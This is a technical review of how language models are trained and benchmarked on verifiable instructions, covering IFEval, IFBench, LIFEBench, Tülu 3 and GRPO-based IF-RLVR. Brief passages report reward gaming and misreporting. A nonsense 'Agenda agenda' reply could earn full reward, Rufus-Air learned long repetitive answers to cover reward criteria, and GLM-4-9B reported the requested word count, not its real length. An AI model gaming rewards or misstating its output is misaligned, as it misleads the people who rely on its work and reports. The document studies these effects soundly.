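Developers may also prepare some models more thoroughly than others for a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer who knows that benchmarks use multiple-choice questions might include many such questions in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, whereas leaking the test questions themselves into the training data is cheating.

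They tested 56 models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy and C is pretraining computation, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. c is the point where accuracy begins to rise above r, the score from random guessing, and α is how fast it rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. ε is noise.

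The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same large set of relevant examples, and both leads shrank to about half a point. To check the explanation, they trained only some of the older models this way. Those models led the other older ones by 9 and 22 points, and giving every model the same training removed those gaps too.

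The extra training also changed the apparent effect of size. Before it, MMLU scores rose above chance only at about the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The small models' earlier scores had reflected a lack of training on the task rather than an inability to do it.

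The study did not include IFEval, so extending its result to verifiable constraints is an inference, though a reasonable one. Qwen2.5's developers generated responses to prompts in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following, checked them, and used about 150,000 pairs of passing and failing responses for DPO. Such practice could account for much of the improvement between generations, but it probably does not explain the flat IFEval curve of 2026 alone. After equal practice, models with more pretraining still did better on MMLU, and computation predicted their scores more accurately than it had before the practice. Either satisfying a constraint needs less capacity than storing knowledge does, or the small models are now so close to the maximum IFEval score that the difference does not show.

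### What would a controlled experiment hold fixed?

A controlled experiment would train dense models of several sizes with the same architecture and pretraining text, and without distillation from a larger model. Each model would then receive the same post-training examples, with settings such as the learning rate tuned separately for each size, because a setting that suits a 70B model may handicap a 1B model. The experimenters would repeat the training to measure chance variation. They would test every model with the same metric and conditions, and include constraint types that no model was trained on.

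An experiment on model size can usefully hold either the amount of training text or the amount of computation fixed, but not both. If all the models train on the same amount of text, the larger ones use more computation, so the experiment measures the combined effect of size and computation. If they all use the same amount of computation, the larger ones train on less text, so the experiment measures the combined effect of greater size and less text.

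Guo and colleagues come close to giving models of different sizes equal practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B to follow constraints, using reinforcement learning on 3,625 prompts. The 7B model's compliance rose from 72.6% to 83.7% and the 32B model's from 79.5% to 87.4%, so the gap shrank from 6.8 points to 3.7. But training removed about 40% of the failures at each size, and the 7B model failed about 1.3 times as many prompts as the 32B model both before and after training. This suggests that practice and size both help, and that the gap shrank partly because both scores were approaching 100%. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because it comes from only two models and the final gap has a standard error of about 2 points.

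### Which constraints are hard on their own?

A single score combines constraints of very different difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built ManyIFEval from 15 of IFEval's constraint types and measured how often GPT-4o satisfied each one when it was the only constraint in the prompt.

| Constraint | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Title; quotation marks around the response; no commas | 1.00 |
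| Include given keywords | 0.98 |
| All capitals; all lower case | 0.97 |
| Use a keyword a given number of times | 0.96 |
| Avoid given keywords; include placeholders | 0.95 |
| Number of bullet points | 0.88 |
| Number of paragraphs; number of words in capitals | 0.87 |
| Character count | 0.81 |
| Sentence count | 0.73 |
| Specific character count | 0.62 |

The last label appears to mean how often a particular letter occurs, and "character count" probably means word count, since IFEval has constraints on both but none on total characters. The true range is also wider than the table shows, because Harada and colleagues dropped constraint types with very low success rates, such as specifying the first word of a particular paragraph.

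Harada and colleagues conclude that inserting text or keeping to a simple pattern is easy, while controlling length or count is harder. They found the same pattern in computer code. GPT-4o always included a licence notice and indented correctly, but it kept lines within 79 characters only 87% of the time and used variable names of at least three characters throughout 79% of the time.

Some counting constraints are easy, however. Compliance was 96% for using a keyword a set number of times, far higher than for producing a set number of sentences. Difficulty also depends on whether the limit is a minimum or a maximum. One ManyIFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words in which the letter "m" appears at least six times. Ordinary English of that length contains roughly 50 of them, so the model can ignore the constraint and still pass. A limit of fewer than six would affect almost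 every sentence.

Size made a modest difference on these single constraints. Gemma 2 passed 80% of them at 2B and 91% at 9B, and Qwen2.5-72B passed 95%. The differences grow when a prompt contains many constraints. These models date from 2024, and later ones do better. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, failed at most one of the 216 single-constraint prompts at its highest reasoning setting, so by then the best models could follow even the difficult types in this list.

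### Length is harder than IFEval suggests

IFEval mostly sets minimum and maximum lengths, which a wide range of response lengths can satisfy. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tests exact lengths. It combines 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese), and three kinds of limit: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This gives 10,800 prompts.

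Unlike IFEval, LIFEBench gives partial credit. If d is the difference between the actual and requested length, divided by the requested length, the score for an exact length is

100 · e^(5d) when the response is too short (d < 0), and
100 · e^(−2d) otherwise.

When a prompt asks for 1,000 words, a 900-word response scores 61 and a 1,100-word response scores 82. Zhang and colleagues penalize short responses more because a user can delete extra text.

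Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60 on exact lengths. The best was o3-mini at 75.4, the score a response would get for being about 6% too short or 14% too long. Maximum lengths were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90, presumably because a short answer satisfies most upper limits. Only six models scored above 90 on minimum lengths.

Pairs from the same family show that size helped unreliably. The Qwen3 figures are for the models with reasoning turned off.

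| Models | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 38.1 to 42.4 | 82.3 to 88.8 | 71.8 to 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 37.3 to 50.6 | 97.6 to 93.8 | 71.0 to 84.2 |
| Qwen3, 32B to 235B-A22B | 57.6 to 52.1 | 97.2 to 95.6 | 87.4 to 90.3 |

A tenfold increase in size raised Qwen2.5's score on exact-length constraints by 13 points, and a similar increase raised Llama 3.1's by 4. Qwen3's score fell by more than 5 points as size increased. The newer Qwen3-32B scored 7 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B with fewer than half the parameters.

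The requested length mattered more. At 128 words or fewer, o3-mini scored above 80. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average stopped early, refused or otherwise avoided the task. Training on long texts helped at that length, where LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, a version of Llama built for long outputs, scored 22 points higher than its base model. But averaged over all lengths, it scored 31.9, compared with 38.1 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so the training had not taught it to control length in general.

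### Why is counting harder than including a word?

The likely explanation is that language models write one token at a time and cannot change tokens they have already written. A model has hundreds of opportunities to include the word "harvest", and nothing it writes later can undo that. To avoid commas, it only has to reject one kind of token at each step, without keeping count of the steps.

To meet an exact length, the model has to keep a running total, estimate how much text the remaining points will need, and end the response sensibly at the right moment. If it still has three points to make at word 480 of 500, it can't shorten what it has already written. A limit on the number of sentences poses the same difficulty. Using a keyword three times is much easier because the model only has to count a few easily recognized items.

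Tokens also obscure the words and letters that the verifier counts. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so the number of tokens is not the number of words. Letters are obscured even more, because a model that receives "harvest" as a single token must have learned its spelling from other text. This would explain why letter counts have the lowest success rate in ManyIFEval, though neither benchmark separates the effect of tokens from other causes.

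Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could accurately report the length of their responses by asking them to end each one with a word count. The reported counts tended to be too low when responses overshot a short target and too high when they fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a Chinese open-weight model, reported the requested number even when its response was a different length, which suggests that it copied the target without counting.

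Reasoning partly makes up for a model's inability to revise its answer as it writes, because the model can first write a draft, count its words and change it. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this at three target lengths, but it only partly solved the problem at short lengths and still failed at longer ones.

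## What does post-training add?

Developers usually publish one score for a finished model, so readers can't see what each stage of training contributed. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and the models from every stage. The 8-billion-parameter model passed 72.8% of IFEval's prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 82.4% after the final stage. Researchers at the institute later reached 92.2% by devoting the last stage entirely to constraints. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 86.0%.

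### Tülu 3 from stage to stage

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8B model after DPO and replaced the last stage with IF-RLVR, a form of RLVR that rewards the model for satisfying the constraints in an instruction. The Tülu 3 scores are prompt-level loose, and Pyatkin and colleagues list their own result beside them.

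| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| RLVR (as released) | 82.4 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| IF-RLVR instead, from the DPO model | 92.2 | | |

At 8B, DPO added 8.3 points and the original RLVR stage added 1.3. IF-RLVR added 11.1 points to the DPO model's score, which removed 59% of its failures. The two reinforcement learning stages differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why IF-RLVR was so much more effective. The original stage mixed constraints with mathematics problems and used only IFEval's 25 constraint types. IF-RLVR dropped the mathematics, used more than twice as many constraint types, and often put several constraints in one prompt.

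Training on IFEval's constraint types began before either of these stages, during SFT. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 example instructions covering all 25 types, and GPT-4o wrote variations on them from the viewpoint of invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. This gave 29,980 prompts with responses, about 3% of the SFT data. Prompts with IFEval-style constraints also made up about a fifth of the pool for DPO. Lambert and colleagues screened their data for copies of the test prompts, but the model was still trained on the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. Even the 72.8% score therefore reflects what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task.

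### Is training worth more than size?

After SFT, the 70B model led the 8B model by 9.3 points. Between the released versions, the lead was 0.8 points, which is well within sampling error. The released 405B model is fifty times the size of the 8B model, and its 3.6-point lead could also be due to chance. IF-RLVR added three times as many points with no increase in size, and the resulting model led the released 405B model by 6.2 points, more than three times the standard error of that difference.

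That comparison favours training, because the 405B model did not receive the same training. When Guo and colleagues trained a 7B and a 32B model on the same prompts, the 32B model kept its lead. Tülu 3's scores also rise unusually little with size. Meta's own post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, which Lambert and colleagues tested, gained 7.4 points between 8B and 70B, scoring 80.6 at 8B, 88.0 at 70B and 88.4 at 405B.

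A better way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare models built on the same pretrained model. Lambert and colleagues tested four that derive from Llama 3.1 70B. On IFEval, Hermes 3 scored 76.0, Nemotron 79.9, Tülu 3 83.2 and Meta's own version 88.0. The 12-point range is almost as large as the 13-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. Post-training for other goals can evidently lower compliance. Nemotron's developers started from Meta's version, and their extra training raised its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how good the responses are, from 33.4 to 66.1 but lowered its IFEval score by 8 points.

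The starting model still matters, however. Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to three models that had already been through some post-training.

| Starting model | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 57% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 33% |

All three models improved by 11 to 14 points, but OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, ended with about the same score that Qwen2.5 had started with. The models differ in both pretraining and earlier post-training, so the experiment does not show which of these explains OLMo 2's lower score.

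### How IF-RLVR works

The method repeats six steps.

1. **Take a request.** Pyatkin and colleagues draw a prompt at random from Tülu 3's SFT data.
2. **Append constraints.** They add between one and n constraints, chosen from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types that they wrote for training. A list of known conflicts keeps out contradictory pairs, such as all capitals with all lower case.
3. **Sample responses.** The model writes 16 responses to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
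4. **Run the verifiers.** For each response, every constraint's program returns a pass or a fail.
5. **Sum the rewards.** Each response gets a single number based on its verdicts.
6. **Update the model.** An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes the better responses in the group more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The reward for a response to a prompt with n constraints is

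R = Σᵢ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ, for i from 1 to n,

where vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that can make some constraints count more than others. If a pass is worth 1 and every multiplier and weight is also 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints satisfied.

Suppose the request is to announce that Tuesday's staff meeting has moved to room 4. The announcement must have at most 25 words, use the word "agenda" at least twice, and contain no commas. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a group of four responses instead of 16.

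| Response | At most 25 words | "Agenda" twice | No commas | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The staff meeting on Tuesday has moved to room 4. The agenda is attached. Please send agenda items to Priya. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B. Tuesday's staff meeting has moved to room 4. The agenda is attached. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C. Hello everyone, Tuesday's staff meeting has moved to room 4. The agenda is attached, so send agenda items soon. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
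| D. Hello everyone, Tuesday's staff meeting has moved to room 4. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward of 2 means little by itself, since it would be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO therefore compares each response with the others in its group. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses GRPO for a different kind of instruction, writes the comparison as

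Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Aᵢ is called the advantage. Here the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.41 for D.

The update then raises the probability of every token in A, given the text before it, and lowers the probability of every token in D. GRPO limits how far one update can move these probabilities, because a large jump based on a few samples could damage the model. It doesn't identify which words earned the reward, so the word "Priya" gets the same push as the second "agenda". Such accidents average out only over many prompts. The reward also doesn't depend on the request, so the two-word response "Agenda agenda" would also earn 3. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their training reduced response quality.

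### Partial credit and wasted groups

Developers disagree on whether to reward a response that satisfies only some of the constraints. Under an all-or-nothing rule, response A would receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. The advantages would be +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the rest, so training would discourage B, which missed one constraint, as strongly as D, which missed two. If A were not in the group, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, whereas a summed reward would still favour B and C over D. However, the all-or-nothing rule has the benefit of matching prompt-level accuracy.

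*VISA* (2026), which trains models to follow constraints in questions about images, uses the share of constraints satisfied as the reward. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to an equally weighted sum because every response in a group answers the same prompt. Taking the share divides all the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation by the same number, so the advantages don't change.

None of these rules provides a training signal when all the responses in a group earn the same reward. Identical rewards are common with constraints because the reward can take only a few values. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) addresses this partly by sampling some responses more randomly than others, which makes the group more varied. It improved compliance in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, with the largest gains on complex instructions.

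Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different risk, because it can amplify a verifier's errors. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single success among 16 responses gets an advantage of 3.75, almost four times what each success gets in an evenly split group. This is useful when the success is genuine, because the model most needs to learn from such rare examples. But if a faulty verifier passes one bad response and fails the other 15, training reinforces the bad response just as strongly.

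### What changes when the training data change?

Pyatkin and colleagues tested IF-RLVR with several ablations, which are experiments that remove or alter one part of a method to see how much it matters. Most started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after DPO.

One experiment varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Models trained with up to five or six constraints did better on IFEval than models trained with up to three, although no IFEval prompt has more than three. This is probably because more constraints give the verifiers more to check in each response and make all 16 responses less likely to earn the same reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

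A second experiment changed the numbers inside the constraints. A test prompt might set a maximum of between 1 and 20 sentences, while the training prompts set maximums between 20 and 40. Models trained on non-overlapping ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range, so part of what a model learns is tied to particular values. This fits the finding by Dong, Zhang and colleagues that small changes to a word limit can make a model fail. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

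Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of constraint at a time from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing letter case or format constraints barely affected it, and the model still scored 89.7%.

| IFEval category | Before IF-RLVR | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 20.7 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 16.1 |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
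| Detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 |

Format constraints had little room to improve, so leaving them out of training could make little difference. Length constraints had the most room, and they also require a model to plan ahead. Length remained the weakest of the four categories even after training.

### GRPO against DPO on the same prompts

Verifiers can also produce data for DPO, which is simpler to run because the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO. They collected responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints, and for each prompt they paired a response that satisfied every constraint with one that broke at least one. They then trained with each method on the resulting 31,751 prompts.

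| Starting model | After DPO training | After GRPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT and DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 |

GRPO led DPO by about 9 points when training started from the SFT model and by about 10 when it started from the DPO model. It is unclear whether the extra DPO helped the DPO model at all, because Pyatkin and colleagues label these results "strict", which could refer to either the scoring or the set of pairs they also call "strict". The model fell slightly from 81.1 if the scores are loose, but it may have gained a point or two if they are strict.

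Hard prompts were scarce in the paired data. The best of the five models, Qwen-72B, satisfied every constraint in 26% of its responses. Only 2% of the five models' fully correct responses were to prompts with five constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues see it as an advantage of GRPO that it doesn't need a model to have solved a prompt beforehand. But both methods used the same prompts here, so the shortage of hard prompts cannot explain GRPO's lead.

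A more plausible explanation is that GRPO trains a model on its own current mistakes, while these DPO pairs came from other models. An earlier experiment suggests that this matters, but the size of the effect is unclear. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used verifiers to build training data for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, and compared ordinary DPO with an online version, in which the model being trained writes the responses for each new round of pairs. Online DPO scored 1.9 points higher than ordinary DPO on IFEval when Qwen2-72B generated the original data, and 0.2 points higher when GPT-4 did. Other differences between GRPO and DPO, including GRPO's use of 16 graded responses instead of one pair, may therefore account for much of the 10-point gap. Pyatkin and colleagues did not test online DPO.

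### Adding a judge to the verifiers

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combined code checks with a model judge, so that training could also reward constraints such as a formal tone. Code checked the "hard" constraints, which were length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judged the "soft" ones, such as style and content. Each gave a response 1 if it met all the constraints of that type and 0 otherwise, and the reward was the average of the two scores.

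GRPO training on about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, raised the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model's prompt-level strict score from 68.4 to 84.5. The released Tülu 3, which had gone through both DPO and RLVR, scored 79.7 on the same tests.

In their ablation, they trained the same model with parts of the reward removed. CFBench, in the last column, covers a much broader range of constraints than IFEval.

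| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Code plus a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 71.0 |

Code alone did surprisingly badly on IFEval, which contains only hard constraints. It did worse than the judge alone, even though QwQ-32B was much less accurate than code at telling which of two responses broke a hard constraint. Peng and colleagues conclude that rewarding only hard constraints is suboptimal, but they also mention a simpler explanation that fits their data. About 78% of the constraints were soft, so code had fewer than 1.4 constraints to check per prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used code alone on prompts in which every constraint was checkable,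 and raised the same SFT model's IFEval score to 85.8%. Code is evidently enough to reach a high IFEval score if the prompts contain enough constraints it can check. The stronger evidence for using a judge comes from CFBench, where leaving it out lowered the score by 13 points.

The quality of the judge also matters, because replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which rewards responses using a checklist marked by a language model, similarly found that results depend heavily on both the judge and the checklist. QwQ-32B was slow, however, taking up about 80% of each training step even with eight specialised processors to itself. Peng and colleagues trained a 7B judge to imitate QwQ-32B while running on a single processor, and the model trained with this judge scored 80.0 on IFEval.

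### More data or better data?

Developers often improve SFT by discarding weak examples. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, tested five ways of selecting the best 10% of a general instruction dataset. Training on the selected subsets gave better results than training on the full dataset on most tests of knowledge and response quality, but the full dataset gave a higher average across the four IFEval metrics in every comparison.

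| Model and dataset | Full dataset | Best 10% subset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 |

Han and Huang infer that following instructions depends more on the scale of the data than on its quality. The results point in a consistent direction, but the experiment cannot fully support that conclusion. Every model went through its data three times, so those trained on a full dataset also had about ten times as many updates as those trained on a selected 10%. The IFEval comparison also lacked a random 10% subset, so we cannot tell whether selection helped less than the lost data hurt, or whether it did harm by discarding examples with unusual constraints.

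Dong, Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they selected data by running verifiers. They wrote several verifiers for each instruction and kept only the examples that passed enough of them. As they raised the threshold for instructions, the dataset shrank and the trained model's score rose. For responses, the score peaked at a required pass rate of 80% and fell at 100%. Even with 1/64 of their DPO pairs, or roughly 230, Qwen2-7B reached nearly 55% on IFEval, compared with 59.3% for the full set. Much of the lower score probably came from the SFT that preceded DPO, which had already brought the model to 52.9%.

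These results are compatible because "quality" means different things in them. None of the five methods that Han and Huang tested checks whether a response obeys its constraints. A well-written example that violates a word limit could therefore be selected, even though it would fail a verifier and train the model to violate such limits. The most useful data for compliance seem to be examples with correct responses and a wide variety of constraints, and a small general-purpose subset is not guaranteed to have either.

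### Constraint training in 2026

Constraint training has since become one stage among many. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that developers of the most complex models have not published their full methods. Chang and colleagues at Amazon are an exception. They trained Rufus-Air from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and published a prompt-level IFEval score for each stage.

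| Model | IFEval |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, as its own developer released it | 83.0 |
| Rufus-Air after SFT | 88.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning and code | 90.5 |
| After reinforcement learning on instructions | 94.5 |
| Finished model | 95.4 |

The finished model scores 12 points higher than the official release, though both had the same pretraining. SFT on nine million examples accounts for the first 5 points of that lead, but second and third passes over those examples did not improve the IFEval score. The instruction stage then removed 42% of the remaining failures and raised the IFBench score by 14 points.

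That stage used 14,000 single-turn prompts with two to six checkable constraints each, as well as 13,000 longer conversations. A larger model wrote the constraints and Python code to verify them. Chang and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met every requirement. To suit that rule, they dropped any prompt that their model already passed more than 80% of the time and any that the larger model failed four times in a row. In an earlier attempt, they had also rewarded desirable but optional features, with about ten criteria per prompt. The model learned to write long, repetitive responses that covered as many criteria as possible, so they limited the reward to what a response must contain.

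### Does the training create a new ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Peng and colleagues measured how often at least one of 64 responses to an IFEval prompt satisfied every constraint. For the Tülu 3 SFT model, before reinforcement learning, this rate was more than 20 points higher than its single-response score, which puts it above 88%. After training, the single-response score was 84.5%. This is still below what the SFT model could already reach with 64 attempts, so training mainly made compliant responses more frequent.

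Some of those early successes were surely luck. If a model writes 64 summaries of varying length, a few may fall between 350 and 400 words even if it has no control over length. A user who gets one response cannot rely on luck, so making success reliable is an improvement even if the model gains no new ability. The model's starting point still matters, because GRPO has very little to reinforce if the model almost never satisfies a constraint.

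## Do the gains carry over to constraints a model has not practised?

The training that raised Tülu 3 8B to 92.2% on IFEval covered all 25 of IFEval's constraint types. On IFBench, whose constraint types are meant to be new to the model, the same training raised its score from 25.5% to 44.6%. The training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench, so the improvement only partly carried over.

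### What IFBench tests

Pyatkin and colleagues asked language model users to suggest constraints and wrote others themselves. They kept those that a Python function could easily check, which gave 58 types in seven groups.

| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | nest parentheses and brackets at least five levels deep |
| Words | 13 | use only words whose length is a prime number |
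| Custom | 11 | list the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
| Count | 9 | mention at least N different people by name |
| Ratio | 5 | write two declarative sentences for every interrogative one |
| Sentence | 3 | make each sentence exactly N words longer than the last |
| Copy | 3 | copy the words between two given positions in the prompt |

Many of these constraints require more planning than IFEval's. Under the 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, a response with ten statements needs exactly five questions, so each sentence the model adds changes what the rest must contain.

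The custom prompts are complete on their own, but for the other groups, Pyatkin and colleagues added one or two constraints to real users' requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used only requests missing from WildChat's public release, so that no model could have trained on them. The test has 300 prompts. A separate list for training, called IFTrain, has 29 constraint types, such as putting square brackets around every word.

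The constraint types in IFBench are held out of the training data, but some closely resemble types in IFTrain. For example, IFTrain includes instructions to write one palindrome and to avoid repeating any word, while IFBench includes instructions to write ten palindromes and to limit how often a word appears. Both lists include the instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. A gain on IFBench therefore reflects both transfer to new constraints and practice on very similar ones.

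### Overfitting or harder constraints?

In July 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval, learning its 25 constraint types rather than a general ability to satisfy constraints. They reason that both tests use the same task and scoring, so the new constraints must cause the lower scores.

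Models can score lower on new constraints either because the constraints are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones, and a text made only of words with prime-numbered lengths is harder to write than one without commas, so some gap would appear even if no model had practised IFEval's types. To separate the two explanations, an experiment must vary how much a model has practised while keeping the tests the same.

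Lambert and colleagues tested this with IFEval-OOD, a forerunner of IFBench with 52 constraint types. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two versions of the 8B Tülu 3 model, one on their full dataset and one without the examples written from the viewpoint of invented people. Those examples include the practice on IFEval's constraint types.

| SFT data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
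| Full dataset | 72.8 | 17.6 | 55.2 |
| Without the persona examples | 53.6 | 18.0 | 35.6 |

Practice raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not raise the score on the unfamiliar types. DPO later raised the IFEval-OOD score to 23.9, so that test was not too hard to show an improvement. Both rows use the same two tests, so only practice can explain why the gap between the scores is 20 points wider in the first row. Those 20 points are about a third of the full gap. The other 36 could come from IFEval-OOD having harder constraints, or from IFEval-like instructions elsewhere in the training data.

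Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 DPO model on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraint types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the number of types affected the IFBench score much less.

For Tülu 3, difficulty and overfitting both contribute to the gap, and difficulty probably accounts for more of it. It is less certain how far this applies to proprietary models such as GPT-4.1, because outsiders can't remove examples from their training data. Neither experiment has matched the difficulty of practised and unpractised constraints. To do that, researchers could write one large pool of constraint types, split it at random, and train on only one half.

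### Which gains carry over?

Pyatkin and colleagues give results for four of the seven IFBench groups, before and after IF-RLVR on the Tülu 3 DPO model.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |

Similar constraints in the training data may explain part of the jump in word-level constraints, since at least five of the 13 types have a close match there. They are less likely to explain the 29-point gain in format constraints, which have few close matches in IFTrain. Some of the transfer therefore seems to extend beyond constraints similar to those in training. Count constraints gained least, although IFTrain includes plenty of counting.

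A high IFEval score after training is a poor predictor of how much a model has gained on IFBench. Three models that had already been post-trained finished with almost the same IFBench score, even though their final IFEval scores were 18 points apart.

| Starting model | IFBench before | IFBench after | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 25.5 | 44.6 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 45.9 | 89.1 |
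| OLMo 2 Instruct | 16.7 | 44.6 | 74.5 |

Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR directly to pretrained models. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, so it did worse than the trained Tülu 3 model on practised constraints and better on new ones. However, the pretrained models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which may explain the better score on new constraints.

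The choice of training prompts seems to matter a lot. In the comparison of GRPO with DPO, the GRPO model that started from Tülu 3 DPO scored 89.7 on IFEval, 2.5 points below the best version, and 30.6 on IFBench, 14 points below. A difference between strict and loose scoring could explain some of this, but probably not most of it. GRPO's lead over DPO also shrank from about 9 or 10 points on IFEval to between 1 and 3 on IFBench, so most of its advantage was on constraint types that the models had practised.

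Two later studies tested whether training on IFTrain helps with other kinds of task. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) took the pretrained Qwen3-8B, trained it on IFTrain, and tested it on mathematics problems with constraints on the response. The share of responses that satisfied the constraints rose from 25.0% to 43.1%. On a second test, which constrains the written reasoning instead, it rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. The gains in compliance therefore carried over to a very different kind of request, but the answers were correct about as often as before.

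Training on mathematics alone also raised the model's average success rate on IFBench by 3.2 points. Part of any gain after reinforcement learning may therefore not come from practising constraints, at least when training starts from a pretrained model.

Transfer was much weaker in *LIFT*, whose benchmark asks for a document and attaches constraints to particular sections. Some constraints are checkable, such as writing one section in German, but others specify what a section must discuss. Training on IFTrain barely improved scores on this benchmark and lowered them on AdvancedIF, where a person or a model grades responses against written criteria that no program can check. Practice with checkable constraints seems to help mainly with other checkable constraints.

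### Does IFBench's later rise show a general skill?

IFBench's constraints and verifiers had been public for more than a year by November 2026, when the best score was 83.3%. Some of the constraints had been public since November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues listed the constraints in IFEval-OOD. All six examples in their main text reappear in IFBench. A developer could have generated unlimited practice prompts for these exact constraint types without using the 300 test prompts.

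There is no direct evidence that a leading developer trained on IFBench's constraint types, and broader training can also raise the score. For example, the training stage that raised Rufus-Air's IFBench score by 14 points included prompts that Chang and colleagues generated from a hand-written pool of single constraints. They do not describe the pool as based on IFBench, though it may include some of the same constraint types.

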